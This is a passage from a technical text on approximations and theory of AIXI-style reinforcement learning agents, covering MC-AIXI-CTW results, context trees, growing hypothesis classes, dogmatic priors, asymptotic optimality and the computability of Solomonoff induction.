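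Simulating a step takes about as much computation as learning from a real one, so planning takes more computation than learning by a factor of roughly the horizon times the number of simulations. In the Tiger problem, the agent looked 5 steps ahead and needed 25,000 simulations for near-optimal play, so it simulated about 125,000 steps for each real step it learned from. This took 10.6 seconds per action on an eight-core workstation.

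An agent with such a short horizon has little incentive to explore, so Veness and colleagues had it take random actions with a probability that declined over time.

### Results on small problems

The agent's eight main test problems are small, but most of them hide information from it. In the one-dimensional maze and the 4 × 4 grid, every observation is identical. In the cheese maze, a mouse senses only the walls around it. In Tiger, the agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. It can listen first, and each attempt locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up to open a door. The other three problems are games against fixed opponents: a noughts and crosses player that moves at random, a rock-paper-scissors player that always repeats rock after winning with it, and a player that follows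 an equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker, which uses three cards.

The table gives the experience and search time the agent needed for near-optimal play. The third column is D divided by the number of bits per step, which is roughly how many steps back the context reaches.

| Problem | D (bits) | Steps covered | Steps of experience | Seconds per action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 32 | 11 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
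| Cheese maze | 96 | 9 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 96 | 9 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 7 | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 24 | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 64 | 3 | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 5 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Poker needed the most experience, probably because the best possible gain is only 1/18 of a chip per round and luck obscures it.

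Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other agents that learn from histories. U-Tree splits histories into separate states whenever a statistical test shows that they lead to different returns. Active-LZ builds its contexts with a method from file compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every problem. Active-LZ learned more slowly and could not run noughts and crosses in reasonable time, because it must go through all 19,683 possible observations at every step. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its tests were so slow that it could complete only 50,000 steps in two days.

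The comparison with U-Tree is less certain than the one with Active-LZ, because Veness and colleagues found no public version of U-Tree and had to write and tune their own. MC-AIXI-CTW also used more computation per action than the other algorithms did on the small problems.

To see how much the search contributed, they replaced it with a simpler planner that tries each first action and then acts at random. The average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97 in Extended Tiger but barely changed in the other problems, except rock-paper-scissors, where it fell from 0.25 to 0.20. These problems therefore mostly test how well the agent learns a model, and only Extended Tiger demands much planning.

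A version of the game Pacman was much harder, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent sensed only nearby walls, food smells and whatever was in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it kept improving with more experience and more search. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Each step took 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covered less than four steps, which may explain the trouble in corridors.

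### What the last D bits leave out

A context tree can't represent a dependence on anything more than D bits back. Suppose a light at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end. With the Pacman encoding, the light is outside the context after four steps, so the agent has to guess.

Counting is difficult for the same reason. A lamp might flash once every 100 steps in a world that uses 4 bits per step. With D = 96, the context covers only the last 24 steps. For the 76 steps in each cycle when the context contains no flash, the best tree can only assign a probability of 1/76 to a flash at the next step, whereas a counter would predict every flash exactly.

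Hidden states cause less trouble when recent evidence is enough to identify them. In Tiger, the exact probability that the tiger is on the left depends on everything the agent has heard since it last opened a door. The tree covers only about nine steps, but a few consistent observations make the tiger's location nearly certain. If useful evidence is rarer or older, no tree of the chosen depth can reliably identify the hidden state.

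Even a rule that depends only on bits in the context may need a huge tree. If the next bit is 1 exactly when the last 20 bits contain an odd number of 1s, no shorter context helps, so the tree needs 2^20, or about a million, leaves. The agent must learn the probability at each leaf separately, although a short program could compute the rule. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that large trees would require prohibitive amounts of experience, and they consider it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

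Some later methods enlarge the class without changing what counts as context. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) lets the predictor at each node switch over time between stopping and splitting. The new class strictly contains the old one, but the method takes time of the same order and compressed a standard set of test files better. *Partition Tree Weighting* (2012) handles sources whose probabilities change abruptly. For a coin-like source with s stable periods, its excess loss over n bits is of order s × (log n)². *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) applies the idea to slot machines whose payouts change.

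### Logical state abstractions

Veness and colleagues pointed out that the trees could split on the answers to any fixed set of yes-or-no questions about the history, instead of on the most recent bits, and the same fast averaging would work. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built such an agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. Its designer writes the questions in a formal logic, and they can refer to events arbitrarily far back. A tree would solve the lamp problem with one split on a question such as "has the lamp been dark for 99 steps?"

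A long list of questions makes the class too large to use, so the agent first shortens the list. It takes many small random samples of the questions and checks which questions in each sample help identify situations where a particular reward is likely. It then keeps the questions that pass this check in most of the samples that include them.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. At each step the agent could do nothing, quarantine some of the best-connected people or vaccinate a group of them, and it saw only incomplete and unreliable test results. It started with 1,489 questions, mostly about recent infection rates and its own past actions. Its rewards rose with experience, while those of U-Tree and another method with the same questions did not. The agent learned to quarantine almost all the time when vaccines were weak, which ended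 the epidemic quickly, and to mostly vaccinate when they were strong. With a standard method of selecting questions, it didn't learn at all, so its success depended heavily on the selection step.

The agent also kept vaccinating people after two doses, although further doses had no effect. None of its questions gave it enough information to learn this. Logical abstractions remove the fixed memory limit, but the designer has to anticipate which facts will matter. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) relaxes this requirement by letting an outside source, such as a human partner, supply new knowledge while the agent is running.

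### Learning in place of planning

Other designs keep the context trees but reduce the planning. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own future actions instead of searching for the best ones, and optimizes only its current action. In their experiments with context trees, an approximation to Self-AIXI outperformed a version of the planning agent in three environments and matched it in two. They proved that the ideal Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, under an extra assumption about its policy. However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that this convergence can fail in a computable environment for some choices of prior.

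*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the search. Its agent, AIQI, uses context trees to predict the total reward over the next H steps for each possible action, then usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent learns each total only H steps later, so it keeps H sets of predictions and uses them in rotation.

Kim and Lee compared a context-tree version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. AIQI earned more reward for the same running time on all three. To keep the running time manageable, they stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for AIQI, and cut its simulations on the grid from 500 to 40. MC-AIXI-CTW had needed 5 million steps to play near-optimal poker in the original experiments. The result is good evidence that AIQI uses computation more efficiently, but it doesn't show which agent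 would do better with ample time. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with far more computation.

Predicting returns directly also has a disadvantage, because a return depends on how the agent acts later. Kim and Lee give an example in which an agent earns 1 for choosing action 1 at every step of an episode. Any other first action earns a small but certain reward, say 0.2. Suppose AIQI learns from the history of a policy that completes the full sequence only one time in ten after starting it. In that history, starting with action 1 earns 0.1 on average, so AIQI avoids it. An agent with a model of the environment could work out that the full sequence earns 1. AIQI can still come arbitrarily close to optimal when it learns from its own actions, but Kim and Lee's proof requires its class to contain the true distribution of returns under its own policy.

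## Classes that grow as the agent learns

The designer of a context-tree agent fixes its hypothesis class in advance, and if no tree of the chosen depth can represent the environment, more experience doesn't help. An agent can instead start with a few hypotheses and add more from an infinite list as it learns. Its set is finite at any moment, but if it takes the hypotheses in order, it eventually considers every one. The list can be any countable class, including all computable environments. The drawback is that the agent may act for a long time before it adds the true environment, and it can't tell when it has.

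### Generating hypotheses and choosing actions

Sunehag and Hutter divide an agent into two functions. A hypothesis-generating function takes the history and returns a finite set of environments, and a decision function takes this set and returns an action. In their optimistic agent for a finite list of environments, the hypothesis-generating function only removes environments. For a countable class, they keep the optimistic decision function but let the hypothesis-generating function add environments as well.

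The agent needs a rule for when to add environments to its class. Sunehag and Hutter call a step a point of inconfidence if the environments in the current class disagree by more than epsilon about the value of the policy the agent is about to follow. The designer chooses a budget B(t) that grows without limit, and the agent adds the next environment on the list whenever it has had fewer than B(t) points of inconfidence by step t. An agent whose environments often disagree therefore resolves those disagreements before it adds more environments.

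Sunehag and Hutter state their theorem for deterministic environments and gamma = 0, where only the next reward counts. If C is the number of steps before the true environment enters the set, then

errors by step t ≤ C + points of inconfidence by step t

Once the true environment is in the set, the agent can't err at a step where all its hypotheses agree, for the same reason as with a finite list. At a point of inconfidence, at least two hypotheses predict different rewards, so the observation removes at least one of them. There are therefore always fewer of these points than environments added so far. The agent also never gets stuck partway through the list, because if it stopped adding environments, its points of inconfidence would soon stop too, while B(t) would keep growing.

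If the designer also caps the number of environments added by step t at B(t), the agent makes at most C + B(t) errors. When B(t)/t tends to zero, so does the share of steps with errors, a property called weak asymptotic optimality.

### How fast to add

Suppose a safe lever always gives a reward of 1/2, and next to it is an endless row of other levers, numbered from 1. In environment 0, every lever in the row gives 0. In environment k, lever k gives 1 and the rest of the row gives 0. The agent's class starts with environment 0 and adds the others in order. With B(t) = √t, environment k enters the class at about step k².

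If environment 0 is true, the agent tries each new lever once, gets nothing and removes the environment in which that lever was the best choice. Over a million steps it wastes about 1,000 pulls. If environment 100 is true, the agent earns at most 1/2 per step until about step 10,000, then finds lever 100 and makes no more errors. With the faster schedule B(t) = t^(2/3), it would find lever 100 after 1,000 steps, but it would waste 10,000 pulls in the first million steps if environment 0 were true.

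The table gives the bound C + B(t) for any list on which the true environment is number 100.

| B(t) | Step at which environment 100 enters | Bound over 1 million steps | Bound over 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(2/3) | 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |
| t^(1/2) | 10,000 | 11,000 | about 42,000 |
| t^(1/3) | 1,000,000 | none | 1,001,000 |
| log2 t | about 10^30 | none | none |

No schedule is best for every position on the list. If the true environment were number 10,000, the bound over a billion steps would be about 2 million errors with t^(2/3) and about 100 million with √t. The order of the list matters at least as much as the schedule, so the designer has to put the more plausible environments first, much as a Bayesian gives them more weight.

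When gamma is above zero, adding an environment to the class can also interrupt a plan that the agent has already started. Suppose a lever gives a reward only from the 21st consecutive pull, but after 15 pulls a more favourable environment enters the class and the agent switches to a plan for that one. The 15 pulls earn nothing, although no observation has contradicted the hypothesis behind them. Each environment added after the true one can therefore cause up to two horizons of bad steps, one before it enters and one before the data contradict it. With gamma = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.1, two horizons are about 92 steps.

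The result for stochastic environments is weaker. Sunehag and Hutter assume that every environment on the list gives positive probability to anything that can happen in the true environment, and that for every history some environment on the list is at least as favourable as the true one. The agent then eventually considers the whole list, and the number of errors again stays within a constant of the number of points of inconfidence. But a new environment may disagree with the others for an arbitrarily long time before their predictions converge, so the share of steps with errors need not tend to zero. Sunehag and Hutter suggest removing an environment after a fixed number of disagreements, but leave the proof for later work.

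The agent also has to compute more as it goes on. If the class grows as √t, the agent may have to plan for up to 1,000 environments at step one million, and it can't drop any that still agree with the data.

### Structural risk minimization

Learning theorists handle growing classes in classification with a method called structural risk minimization. Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, describes it for a large class made up of smaller ones, H_1, H_2, H_3 and so on, such as decision trees of depth 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner

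- gives each class a weight, with the weights summing to at most 1,
- finds the hypothesis in each class that makes the fewest errors on the examples,
- adds a penalty to its error rate, which is larger for richer classes and for smaller weights,
- chooses the hypothesis with the lowest total.

The learner can stop after finitely many classes, once the penalties alone exceed the lowest total so far. Since the penalties shrink with more examples, more data lets the learner use richer classes.

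The guarantee depends on which class contains the target. For any hypothesis h in H_k, the learner's error rate exceeds that of h by at most the penalty for H_k plus a small allowance for sampling error. A learner that knew k in advance would have almost the same bound. With m examples and weights proportional to 1/k², not knowing k adds only about

√((ln k)/m)

For k = 100 and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.02, or two extra errors per 100 cases. The optimistic agent might have to wait 10,000 steps for environment 100, because it considers environments one at a time and, unlike a classifier, learns only about the actions it takes. The guarantee for classification also holds when no hypothesis is exactly true.

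Each of the smaller classes can be a single hypothesis. If h has a description of b bits in some fixed language, the learner can give it the weight 1/2^b, and the penalty is √(b × ln 2/(2m)). With 10,000 examples, the penalty is 0.06 for a description of 100 bits and 0.19 for one of 1,000 bits. The learner has to choose the language before it sees the data, since otherwise it could pick one in which its preferred hypothesis has a short description.

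Sutherland warns that the method may favour hypotheses that are too simple, because its penalties come from cautious bounds. In practice, people usually try several classes and compare the results on held-out data.

### Countable classes without a schedule

An agent can also learn a countable class without adding hypotheses over time. Learning a class here means that the agent's share of regret tends to zero in every environment as gamma approaches 1. A countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are.

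To see why, we can list the environments in order and, for each n, choose policies, one for each gamma, that learn the first n environments. For a given gamma, the agent finds the largest n for which the chosen policy has regret below 1/n in each of the first n environments, and follows that policy. Each n meets this condition once gamma is close enough to 1. So as gamma approaches 1, the agent covers more of the list, and its regret in each environment falls towards zero.

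This doesn't give a common speed for the whole class. Suppose only lever k gives reward in environment k, and the nth policy tries the first n levers in order. With gamma = 0.99, the agent can cover 10 levers, because first earning reward on the tenth pull means losing 8.6% of the possible reward, which is less than 1/10. With 11, it could lose 9.6%, which is more than 1/11. With gamma = 0.9999, it can cover 100. However patient the agent is, it earns almost nothing in some environments further down the list.

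A Bayesian agent can consider the whole list from the start. If it gives positive weight to every environment in a learnable countable class, its Bayes-optimal policy learns the class too. Its regret averaged over the prior is no higher than that of a policy known to learn the class, so this average tends to zero. In an environment with weight w, its regret is at most the average divided by w. The weights therefore replace the schedule, and the guarantee is again very weak for an environment with a tiny weight. The Bayes-optimal policy is usually far too hard to compute.

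### Value-stable environments

Some countable classes aren't learnable, since two environments with a trap are enough to rule out any guarantee. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, exclude such cases by requiring that an agent can recover from any finite series of mistakes with a small enough loss of reward. They judge the agent by its average reward over unlimited time.

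Suppose agent A has taken k steps, possibly all bad, and then learns what the true environment is. Agent B has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if A can act from then on so that, over the next n steps,

B's reward − A's reward ≤ d(k) + n × epsilon

for any epsilon above zero, where d(k) may depend on epsilon but must grow more slowly than k. The inequality may fail with some probability, but this probability must shrink quickly as n grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on what happened in the first k steps.

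Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible average reward in all of them. In the deterministic case, the agent works with two hypotheses at a time. It follows the first environment that agrees with the data until its average reward is close to the best that environment allows. Then it tries a rival that predicts a higher average. If the prediction fails, the agent moves on to the next rival. If the prediction keeps coming true, the agent eventually receives more reward than the first hypothesis allows and can reject that hypothesis. Because the reward lost during recovery is small relative to the time already elapsed, the agent can space out its experiments so that they hardly affect its average.

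Any Markov decision process with finitely many states is value-stable if the agent can keep returning to every state. Some environments with infinitely many states are also value-stable. In one example, an agent walks along an endless row of slot machines, one machine at a time, and can return to the first at any moment. After k steps, it needs only about √k more steps to reach the machine where an optimal agent would be.

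The limit on d(k) is necessary. Suppose action a always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, action b always gives 0. In each of the others, b starts to give 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has ever taken a, provided it has taken a at least a minimum number of times, which differs between environments. The agent can always recover, but after 1,000 steps of a it needs 1,001 unrewarded steps of b to find out whether b will start to give 2. An agent that succeeds in every environment where b can give 2 must repeat such tests forever. In the environment where b always gives 0, its average reward therefore repeatedly falls to 1/2 or below, although always taking a would average 1.

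The class must also be countable. Predicting a fixed binary sequence is value-stable, because a wrong guess does no lasting harm, but no agent can learn the uncountable class of all such sequences.

### Where new hypotheses come from

In these theorems the agent works through a list that already exists. In their 2013 paper on evolving hypothesis classes, Sunehag and Hutter consider how an agent, or a scientific community, might generate new laws. They propose that the probability of suggesting a law should be

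(probability of considering it) × (probability that it is true, given the history)

The first factor is 1/2^b, where b is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the law when given the laws already suggested. For example, if a law needs 40 bits by itself but only 5 as a variation on an existing law, its probability of being considered rises from about one in a trillion to one in 32. No algorithm can compute the shortest length in general, so a real generator could only approximate this rule. Once the agent has every law it needs, the number of laws introduced sets a limit on its later errors, as it does with a fixed collection.

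In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, a human suggests new models to the agent. The agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, averages over several models, each of which is itself a mixture of context trees built on logical questions. A model added late has no record, so the agent weights it as if it had made the same predictions as the whole mixture until then. If every model starts with equal weight and the agent hasn't removed any, the tenth model enters with exactly a tenth of the total weight, however long the others have been running. The agent then updates the weights in the usual Bayesian way, using only the rewards. When memory is full, it can drop a model to make room.

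The paper compares the agent's value estimates with those of a sequence of models that may switch to a newcomer k times. The squared differences, added up over all steps, are at most

4 × k × H³ × r² × ln M

where H is the planning horizon, r the largest reward and M the number of models the agent has ever had. With k = 5, H = 10, r = 1 and M = 100, the total is at most about 92,000. Over a million steps, this is a typical error of about 0.3 in a value that can reach 11. However, the theorem averages over histories that the sequence of models itself generates. It therefore assumes that the agent has a correct model at every step, even if a different model is correct later.

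In the experiments, a program replaced the human expert. Every 4,000 steps, it removed the model with the lowest weight and added one that used a larger share of informative questions. On a small taxi problem and the simulated epidemic, DynamicHedgeAIXI did far better than two methods that build decision trees. It also improved faster than a version that gave each new model the weight of the one it replaced. On rock-paper-scissors it was less stable than U-Tree, one of the decision-tree methods, which quickly found the only two questions that mattered. The results show that the agent adopts better models soon after they are added, but the program ensured that better models kept being added. The paper acknowledges that its approach places a huge burden on the human expert, and suggests automating part of the search for questions.

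### Before the truth arrives

Until the true environment enters the set, the agent is misspecified and usually cannot tell. If the data refute every hypothesis it has, it can conclude that something is missing, but it can conclude much less when the remaining hypotheses agree. In the example with the safe lever, suppose that environment 100 is true and B(t) = √t. For the first 10,000 steps, environment 0 predicts every reward correctly, and the agent's hypotheses disagree only on the 99 or so occasions when it tests a newly added one. The agent appears to have learned its environment, but during these steps it never earns more than half of what it could.

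Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent could stop adding environments if it knew it had found the true one, but that it typically can't know this. Their constant C is finite, but neither the agent nor its designer can calculate it without knowing where the true environment is on the list. The theorem also allows any behaviour during those C steps. If the environment contains a trap, the agent may fall into it before considering the hypothesis that predicts the trap.

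Philosophers of science have raised a similar worry that scientists may accept a theory only because nobody has thought of the right alternative. Sunehag and Hutter reply that inquiry can still be rational in a weaker sense if it eventually produces the missing alternatives and is more likely to produce them when the evidence favours them. They accept that a false but useful hypothesis may survive for a long time while people act in ways that keep confirming it. Their proposal helps when the data already favour the missing hypothesis. But in the lever example, the agent has no evidence favouring environment 100 over environment 101 until it pulls one of those two levers, and it has no reason to pull either before the corresponding environment enters its set.

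## AIXI: all computable environments

An agent that adds environments from a list one at a time may take a very long time to reach the true one. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts with every computable environment in its hypothesis class and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A predictor with this class makes few errors, but most of its guarantees do not hold for an agent that acts. No computer can do the exact calculation for either.

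### Weighting programs by length

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has a very low K, because a short loop prints it. Most strings of a million bits have a K of nearly a million, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length, and each program prints at most one string. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

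Ray Solomonoff's prior, published in 1964, is a Bayesian mixture over all these environments in which each has the weight 1/2^K. For sequences of bits there is another definition, which agrees with this one up to a constant factor. Feed the universal machine coin flips as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that the output starts with the string x. Then

M(x) = the sum of 1/2^(length of p) over all programs p whose output starts with x

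This class includes the patterns that smaller classes failed on. Short programs exist for the square-free sequence, the growing runs of heads and tails, the lamp that flashes every 100 steps, and the rule about odd numbers of 1s, which a context tree needs a million leaves to represent.

Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing any more. No algorithm can recognize all of them, so Solomonoff's prior includes them, and its probabilities for the next bit add up to slightly less than 1. One can interpret the shortfall from 1 as the probability that the environment ends.

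### What a predictor pays

On a computable sequence, the weighted vote makes at most log2(1/w) mistakes, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. Solomonoff's weights set w = 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of that hypothesis's shortest description, so the vote makes at most K mistakes even though the class is infinite.

A similar bound holds when the environment is random. The mixture's expected logarithmic loss exceeds that of the true environment by at most ln(1/w), which is K × ln 2. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and q the predictor's. By a standard inequality, Pinsker's, each step adds at least 2(p − q)² to the expected excess loss. Therefore

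expected total of (p − q)² over all steps ≤ K × (ln 2)/2

or about 0.35 × K. If K is 1,000, the total is at most 347. On average, the forecast can then be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 34,700 steps, even if the predictor runs forever.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, compares Solomonoff's predictor with one that knows the true environment and still makes E mistakes on average, because of chance. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most

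K × ln 4 + √(2 × E × K × ln 16)

more. With K = 100 and E equal to a million, this is about 23,700 extra mistakes, or 2.4%.

Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant. A program for one machine also runs on another if a translator comes first, so K rises by at most the translator's length. With a bad choice of machine, the predictor might make 5,000 extra mistakes, but after that it does as well as it would have with a better one.

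### From prediction to action

AIXI is a Bayes-optimal agent with Solomonoff's weights. Its policy maximizes

the sum, over all environments e, of 1/2^K(e) × (the policy's value in e)

To choose an action by this rule, AIXI would have to search the tree of all possible futures, taking the best action at each decision point and averaging over the possible observations that follow. After each real observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

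Part of the prediction guarantee carries over to AIXI. If the true environment is in the class, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. But the guarantee does not cover policies it never tries. In the earlier example with six squares, the Bayesian agent that stays on the first square correctly predicts a reward of 0 but never learns what reward it could get by moving.

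### Dogmatic priors

A larger class doesn't remove this problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the universal machine can be chosen so that AIXI follows almost any fixed policy its designer likes.

Take any computable policy P, such as "always take the first action". Let D be an environment that behaves as AIXI's original mixture predicts for as long as the agent follows P, and gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. Now give AIXI the prior

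½ × D + (epsilon/2) × the original mixture

This prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so the class is as large as before. While the agent follows P, D and the original mixture make the same predictions, so observations leave the ratio of their weights at 1 to epsilon. As a share of the largest possible value, a deviation is worth 0 in D and at most 1 in the original mixture, so its expected value is at most epsilon/(1 + epsilon). AIXI will follow P as long as it expects P to be worth more than epsilon.

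With epsilon = 0.01, AIXI abandons P only if it expects P to earn less than about 1% of the maximum reward. Suppose AIXI is rewarded for each bit of a computable sequence it predicts correctly, and P gets only every third bit right. AIXI keeps following P and earns a third of the possible reward, while an agent that guesses at random earns half on average.

The same change hardly affects a predictor. It divides each hypothesis's weight by at most 200, which raises the mistake bound by log2 200, or less than eight. The predictor sees the right answer whatever it guesses, whereas AIXI would have to deviate from P to find out that D is false.

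The construction also works for Bayesian mixtures over many smaller classes. In a row of slot machines, for example, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent at any machine that sometimes pays. But later punishment can't deter an agent that cares only about the next reward, so AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if its horizon is always one step. A Bayes-optimal agent also approaches the best value in Markov decision processes where it can get from any state to any other, if its effective horizon grows without limit.

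Another bad prior makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. If the agent has two actions and cares only about its first m steps, a universal machine can start every program with m random bits, one for each step, that determine whether the two actions are swapped. Each action is then equally likely to have either effect, so every policy has the same expected value.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such machines are unnatural, but point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A common suggestion is to require short translators to and from some reference machine. However, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can meet this requirement. It needs only about log2(1/epsilon) extra bits to run the original machine's programs, and the original machine can imitate it with a short program if P is simple. The suggestion also leaves open which reference machine to use.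 Solomonoff's bound holds for every universal machine, but these results show that no proof of good behaviour for AIXI can. They don't show that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary programming language.

### Scores that depend on the prior

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighting each environment by 1/2^K. AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined to maximize this average.

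The score is only as objective as the weights. If AIXI uses a suitable dogmatic prior while the measure keeps its original weights, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. With suitable changes to the measure's weights, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter also describe a measure that puts 99.9% of its weight on a single environment, where the first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. Every policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

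A computable policy can come close to AIXI's score by memorizing AIXI's actions for the first k steps. With gamma = 0.99, the rewards after step 459 make up less than 1% of the largest possible value, so memorizing 459 steps is enough to score within 0.01 of AIXI. If there are two possible observations at each step, the lookup table needs about 10^138 entries.

Pareto optimality is defined without weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has it.

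Suppose some policy Q did at least as well as P in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two policies must first choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes P's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. P does better than Q here, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if P is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many states, so the same argument makes Pareto optimality trivial for much smaller classes.

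### Asymptotic optimality

A more modest aim is asymptotic optimality, which means that the agent eventually acts well. Lattimore and Hutter distinguished two versions in 2011. In the strong version, the gap between the agent's value and the best value from the same history tends to zero. In the weak version, only the average of this gap over time must tend to zero, so the agent may still have bad periods as long as they become rare.

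They proved that no deterministic policy achieves the strong version in all computable environments. In the earlier example with "up" and "down", a deterministic agent has to test three downs in a row again and again, forever. Whenever it starts a test in the environment where down never leads to a reward, its value is about 1.4 below the best value of 5.

Randomness can remove this difficulty. Suppose the agent goes down at step t with probability 1/t^(1/3) until going down is rewarded. At step one million this probability is 1% and still falling, so the agent's value approaches 5 if going down is never rewarded. The probability of going down three times in a row is about 1/t, and these probabilities add up to infinity, so if going down is rewarded, the agent will eventually discover it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs a randomized agent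 that achieves the strong version for all computable environments if the agent's effective horizon is bounded.

No computable deterministic policy can achieve even the weak version. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that simulates it, gives no reward while the agent follows it, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. An agent following the policy therefore earns 0 forever, although it could earn the maximum from any step onwards by deviating.

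AIXI isn't computable, so this argument doesn't apply to it, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't weakly asymptotically optimal either. With discounting, AIXI has to start collecting rewards before it has explored enough, so it may keep the biases of its prior forever. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds the missing exploration. When it can expect to learn more than a threshold amount about its environment within its horizon, it follows the policy from which it expects to learn the most. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. The threshold falls over time, and BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal.

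Thompson sampling explores without a separate rule. The agent

- draws one environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight,
- follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon,
- updates the weights and draws again.

Leike proved that, for any countable class containing the true environment, this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between its value and the best value tends to zero. This is weaker than strong asymptotic optimality because the agent commits to each environment it draws for a whole horizon. In the example with up and down, it may sometimes draw an environment where down is about to yield reward, and then follow a bad plan for several steps. These mistakes become rarer but may never stop.

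If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, and the discounting meets mild conditions, asymptotic optimality implies that the agent's regret per step tends to zero. Thompson sampling therefore restores, for a very large class of environments, much of what AIXI can lose under a dogmatic prior. But the guarantee doesn't specify how fast the agent improves, and an agent can satisfy it and still fall into a trap, as it can with a low sample complexity. Leike and Hutter also object that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to lose a very large amount of reward.

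### How far AIXI is from computable

Logicians sort problems that no computer can solve into levels, called the arithmetical hierarchy. A problem is computable if some program always gives the right answer and stops. Questions such as "does this program halt?" are on the first level above the computable problems. A computer can confirm a yes by running the program until it stops, but it may never be able to confirm a no.

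Some problems are only limit computable, which means that a program can reach the right answer if it may revise its answer a finite number of times. To determine whether another program halts, for example, it answers "no" and changes to "yes" if that program stops. Its last answer is always correct, but in general nobody can tell whether the current answer is the last. It is harder to determine whether a program halts on every input. No ordinary program can do this even by revising its answer, but a machine could if it also had an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question. Each further level of difficulty adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all" to the question.

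*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places Solomonoff's prior in this hierarchy. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 1/2^(length of p) whenever a program p finishes printing x. To predict the next bit, it has to divide one such estimate by another, and the ratio can rise or fall as both estimates rise. The prediction is therefore limit computable, but no computer can approach it steadily from one side.

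The prediction isn't computable. If it were, a program could produce a sequence by always choosing the bit to which M gives the lower probability, much like Belot's evil twin. M would then give the first t bits of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2^t. But the sequence would be computable, so it would have some fixed positive weight in the mixture, and the probability of its first t bits could never fall below that weight, however large t is.

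A similar argument shows that AIXI is not computable. If it were, its class would contain the environment that gives no reward until the agent deviates from AIXI's policy, and a reward of 1 forever afterwards. Let w be this environment's weight. As AIXI acts in this environment, its estimate of its own value converges to 0 and eventually falls below w. But deviating is worth at least w, so AIXI's policy would not be optimal under its own prior.

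*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives two reasons why AIXI is harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictions. One is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and a computer can improve its estimates of both forever without learning whether they are equal. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within epsilon of the best avoids this problem.

The other reason is that an environment may end. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever. AIXI would choose the second. If AIXI instead counts every reward it receives before the end, it chooses the first, and the calculation also becomes easier.

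| Task | Where it lies |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next bit with Solomonoff's prior | limit computable, not computable |
| Acting within epsilon of the best in a known environment that never ends | computable |
| Acting exactly optimally in such an environment | limit computable |
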